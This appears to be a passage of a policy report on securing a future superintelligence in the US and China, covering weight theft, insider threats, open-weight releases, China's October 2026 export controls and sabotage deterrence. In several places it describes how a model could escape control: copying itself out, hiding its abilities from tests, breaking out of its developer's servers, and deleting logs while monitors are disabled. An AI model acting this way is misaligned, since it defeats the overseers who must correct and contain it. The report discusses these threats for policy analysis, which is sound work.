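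Some of these measures also restrain the system itself. If a developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief needs 23 days to send out two terabytes, and so does a model trying to copy itself. But strict isolation also makes outside evaluators' work harder, and a developer might use security as an excuse to keep them out.

American developers do not claim to be near the top of this scale. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described more than 100 measures, including limits on outgoing data and a second person's approval for access to weights. It said they were meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated state attacks or insiders. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it gave level 5 as an example of a standard that one company can't meet alone, citing RAND's doubts about that level. Google DeepMind recommends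 level 4 for models that could automate AI research, without saying it has reached that level.

These are the companies' own accounts, and two incidents at OpenAI give some reason to discount them. In 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messages and took details of its technology, and OpenAI told its staff about the breach but not the public. In July 2026 it took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A developer that can miss that much outgoing activity might also miss a theft.

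There is very little evidence about Chinese developers' security. They publish little about how they guard their weights, and outsiders have learned mostly from failures. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million lines of records that included users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it quickly. The mistake was elementary, but DeepSeek had just become famous very suddenly, and an exposed chat database doesn't show how the company stored its weights.

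Chinese companies that publish their best models also have little reason to become good at guarding them, because they need to keep a model private for a few months at most. ByteDance, which keeps its strongest models closed, has probably had more practice.

If China built a superintelligence first, the main threat of theft would come from the United States. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's headquarters network years ago. American companies also design many of the chips on which Chinese models run. In 2025 the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips had backdoors, and Nvidia denied that they did. An American developer would face Chinese hackers, who had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies by 2024. Each country would therefore need level 5 security against the other,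 and there is no good evidence that Chinese developers are closer to it.

### People on the inside

In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year, he had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. A colleague had scanned his badge at Google's entrance to make it seem he was at work when he was in China. Ding did not take model weights, but someone with access to them could have used equally simple tricks.

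China has had trouble with insiders too. ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for deliberately interfering with a model's training, and later sued him for 8 million yuan. The case is worrying partly because he was apparently not a spy, but an intern with a grievance who was still able to damage a training run at one of China's richest companies.

American developers recruit worldwide. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Losing these people would damage American safety research far more than it would help security. Employers can check backgrounds, but most of their staff do not undergo the long investigations the government requires for a security clearance. The government's June 2026 order barring foreigners from two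 Anthropic models relied on nationality, which is a poor test of loyalty.

Chinese developers employ fewer foreigners than American ones, and the state has more power over their staff. News organisations reported in 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports, and that officials had advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. Officials have since discussed making the leak or theft of Chinese AI technology a national-security offence, according to a Reuters report summarised by China AI Dispatch. Such penalties would probably deter some people from selling secrets, but they wouldn't help the state identify someone who had already decided to do so.

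China may therefore be better at stopping staff from leaving with secrets, but nobody has published evidence that developers in either country are good at finding spies who remain on staff.

### Why Chinese developers give their models away

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, points out that a developer cannot contain a model after publishing its weights. Anyone can then get the model without stealing it. Washington took Claude Fable 5 offline within hours in June, but neither Washington nor Beijing could do that to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Fortune (2026) expected the episode to drive users towards open models for that reason.

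Chinese developers have good reasons to publish anyway. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes openness as how a country slightly behind the frontier won trust and users, at some cost in revenue. About 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, says Beijing also sees open weights as a hedge against American restrictions on computing.

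In his Shanghai speech in July, Xi listed openness first of his four points and "security and controllability" second. In Tech Policy Press, Graham Webster argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* finds the same uncertainty across the government. The planning ministry tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, while the standards body began drafting rules for how companies release and reuse open models.

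Support for openness has continued under stricter rules. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that open source was the main theme of the CAC's World Internet Conference in early November.

### The export controls of October 2026

On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Officials had already spent months discussing limits with developers. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) says they held closed meetings in June, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

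Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a frontier model. ChinaTalk lists three alternative tests for such a model: at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. By late October, no published Chinese model was thought to have met the computing test, and the largest had used about a fifth of the required amount. Four, including Kimi K3, had met the parameter test.

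The draft would ban some exports outright. Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the banned technologies include AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, escaping test environments and replicating itself. In *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the law firm Akin describes a narrower ban on malicious-code technology that meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A superintelligence could almost certainly do all of this.

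How a model leaves China matters as much as what it can do.

| What the developer does with a frontier model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| lets foreigners use it through a website or app | no licence |
| publishes its weights | automatic licence |
| runs it on its own servers abroad | possibly an automatic licence |
| licenses the weights to a foreign company | ordinary licence |
| exports banned technology in any of these forms except online access | prohibited |

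An automatic licence is meant to be a formality. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the Commerce Ministry said companies could go ahead with exports of this kind once they had registered. Colville notes that automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days, but nobody has issued one for technology yet. In the headline of its October brief, Concordia AI described the controls as "not the end of open weight".

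The registration requirement is already in force. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release by October 22. The rest was still a proposal on December 3, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described it.

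These rules give Beijing its first routine way to learn that a company is about to publish a powerful model, and its first legal way to hold the model back. The Indian Express opinion article *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the rules are mostly meant as leverage, since the package also covers chip design and solar panels. That may be right, but Beijing could use them just as well to stop a dangerous release.

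The larger weakness is timing, because the controls do not cover technology already in the public domain. A company could register a model as an ordinary frontier system, get its automatic licence and publish it. If officials later found that the model could replicate itself, the controls would no longer apply. The draft also allows foreigners to use powerful models online, so it would do nothing about a misaligned system that broke out of its own developer's servers.

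### Would anyone publish a superintelligence?

A Chinese developer probably would not release a superintelligence openly if it and the government knew what they had. A company that had overtaken everyone would no longer need to give its product away to win attention. Publishing the system would let the Americans run it on their larger supply of chips, and it would give everyone else a power that the Party could not take back. Chinese officials were considering restricting the strongest models to domestic use even while China was behind.

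Companies and regulators might not know how dangerous a system is before it is released. Companies usually judge a model by its test scores, and a misaligned system could hide its abilities. Moonshot removed dangerous hacking material from the data for a recent model, yet Colville reports that the model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking test. If a company can misjudge how its own precautions affect hacking ability, it could misjudge subtler abilities too. Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 a day ahead of schedule in July, so a regulator would have had little time for a second look.

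Guarding a superintelligence might not be enough if its developer had already published the model that came just before it. If a few weeks of automated research separated the two, anyone with enough chips could repeat that research and build a superintelligence too. This risk would exist whichever country arrived first, but it would be larger if China did, because the public model would then be close to the frontier instead of months behind it.

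Commercial interest is the main reason the best American models stay closed. OpenAI published weights in August 2025, but only for models weaker than its flagship. A federal rule controlling exports of the most powerful closed weights lasted only from January to May 2025, and it exempted published weights. A future American developer could decide to publish, and the Commerce Department might have to improvise another letter to stop it. For now, the habits of American companies protect against release better than Chinese policy does, though China's new controls could narrow the difference.

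### Computers in other countries

Chinese developers reportedly do some of their frontier training abroad, so part of a Chinese superintelligence might never have been in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through cloud services "a path of least resistance" around the limits on buying chips. According to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, American rules already presume that a Chinese company's request to buy chips for a data centre outside China will be refused. Renting chips is easier. Congress is considering a bill that would extend the controls to some remote access.

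Hosting the system in foreign data centres would make China's possession of it less secure. A data centre's owner could copy the weights or let someone else copy them. Washington could also press the owner to cut off the Chinese developer's access, perhaps halfway through a repair. China's draft controls would treat putting a frontier model on foreign servers as an export, but The Straits Times reports that servers owned by the Chinese provider could qualify for automatic licences. Beijing would then at least know where the copies were.

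A Chinese developer that realised it had a superintelligence on computers abroad could try to move it to China. If it was renting those computers because it had too few chips at home, it might have to choose between keeping the system somewhere safer and having enough computing power to test it properly.

American developers also use foreign data centres. OpenAI and its partners are building a very large one in Abu Dhabi, and American cloud companies have sites on most continents. In March 2026, drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the war with Iran. But American companies usually own or operate the machines they use abroad, and they have far more computing power at home, so they could keep a superintelligence inside the United States. Given the present distribution of chips, a Chinese developer might not be able to keep one inside China.

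### When a rival attacks the project

A government that fears a superintelligence and can't steal it may try to sabotage it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

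Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Katzke and Futerman, expect a great power to attack a rival's project rather than be dominated. They think it would also attack to prevent a loss of control. Its spies would watch the project, and if the rival came too close to superintelligence, its hackers could quietly spoil the training run. If that failed, it could attack power stations or data centres. Since both sides know this, neither should expect to win by racing ahead alone. They think this situation more or less exists already, and they want governments to make it more stable by saying clearly what they would attack, placing data centres away from cities and agreeing on ways to inspect each other's projects.

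If the theory is right, fear of attack could make a superintelligence easier to control. A government that expected sabotage might postpone the most dangerous step, such as letting AI systems improve themselves without supervision, and offer inspections to show that it had. The delay would give both countries more time for safety research.

The same fear could make the leading country hurry. Suppose its officials expect a 10% chance each month of an attack that would end the project. They would then have about a 39% chance of completing nine months of testing before an attack, compared with 81% for two months. They may also move the project underground and cut off the outside evaluators who were most likely to notice a fault.

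An attack could damage the safeguards without stopping the system. Hackers who couldn't reach the weights might disable the software that monitors the model, or corrupt its training data in ways that gave it unintended goals. Strange behaviour would also be harder to interpret, because either hackers or the system itself could be the cause. If logs went missing, engineers might spend a week looking for foreign hackers while the system that had deleted the logs kept running.

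Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND were among those who replied to the theory in 2025. A missile launch is an obvious trigger for nuclear retaliation, but a superintelligence may emerge from a training run that looks like any other. Destroying a data centre would also leave the researchers, their methods and any backup of the weights intact, so the victim could start again within months, with a strong motive for revenge. A government that doubted it could do lasting damage later might strike early.

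Supporters of deterrence can answer that a threat doesn't have to be certain to make leaders cautious, and that projects needing hundreds of thousands of chips are hard to hide. Spies can also watch a laboratory with weak security fairly closely. But deterrence then depends on the same weak security that lets a thief take the weights. A project at RAND's security level 5 would be much safer from theft, but its rival would know much less about when to attack.

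Nobody has tested the theory, and both countries would be exposed to this kind of pressure. China would probably be more exposed if it reached superintelligence first. It has fewer chips to spare after an attack, and some of those it uses are in places it can't defend. The Americans might also think they had only weeks to act. The United States has more data centres to fall back on, and a Chinese government six to eight months behind might still hope to catch up by other means.
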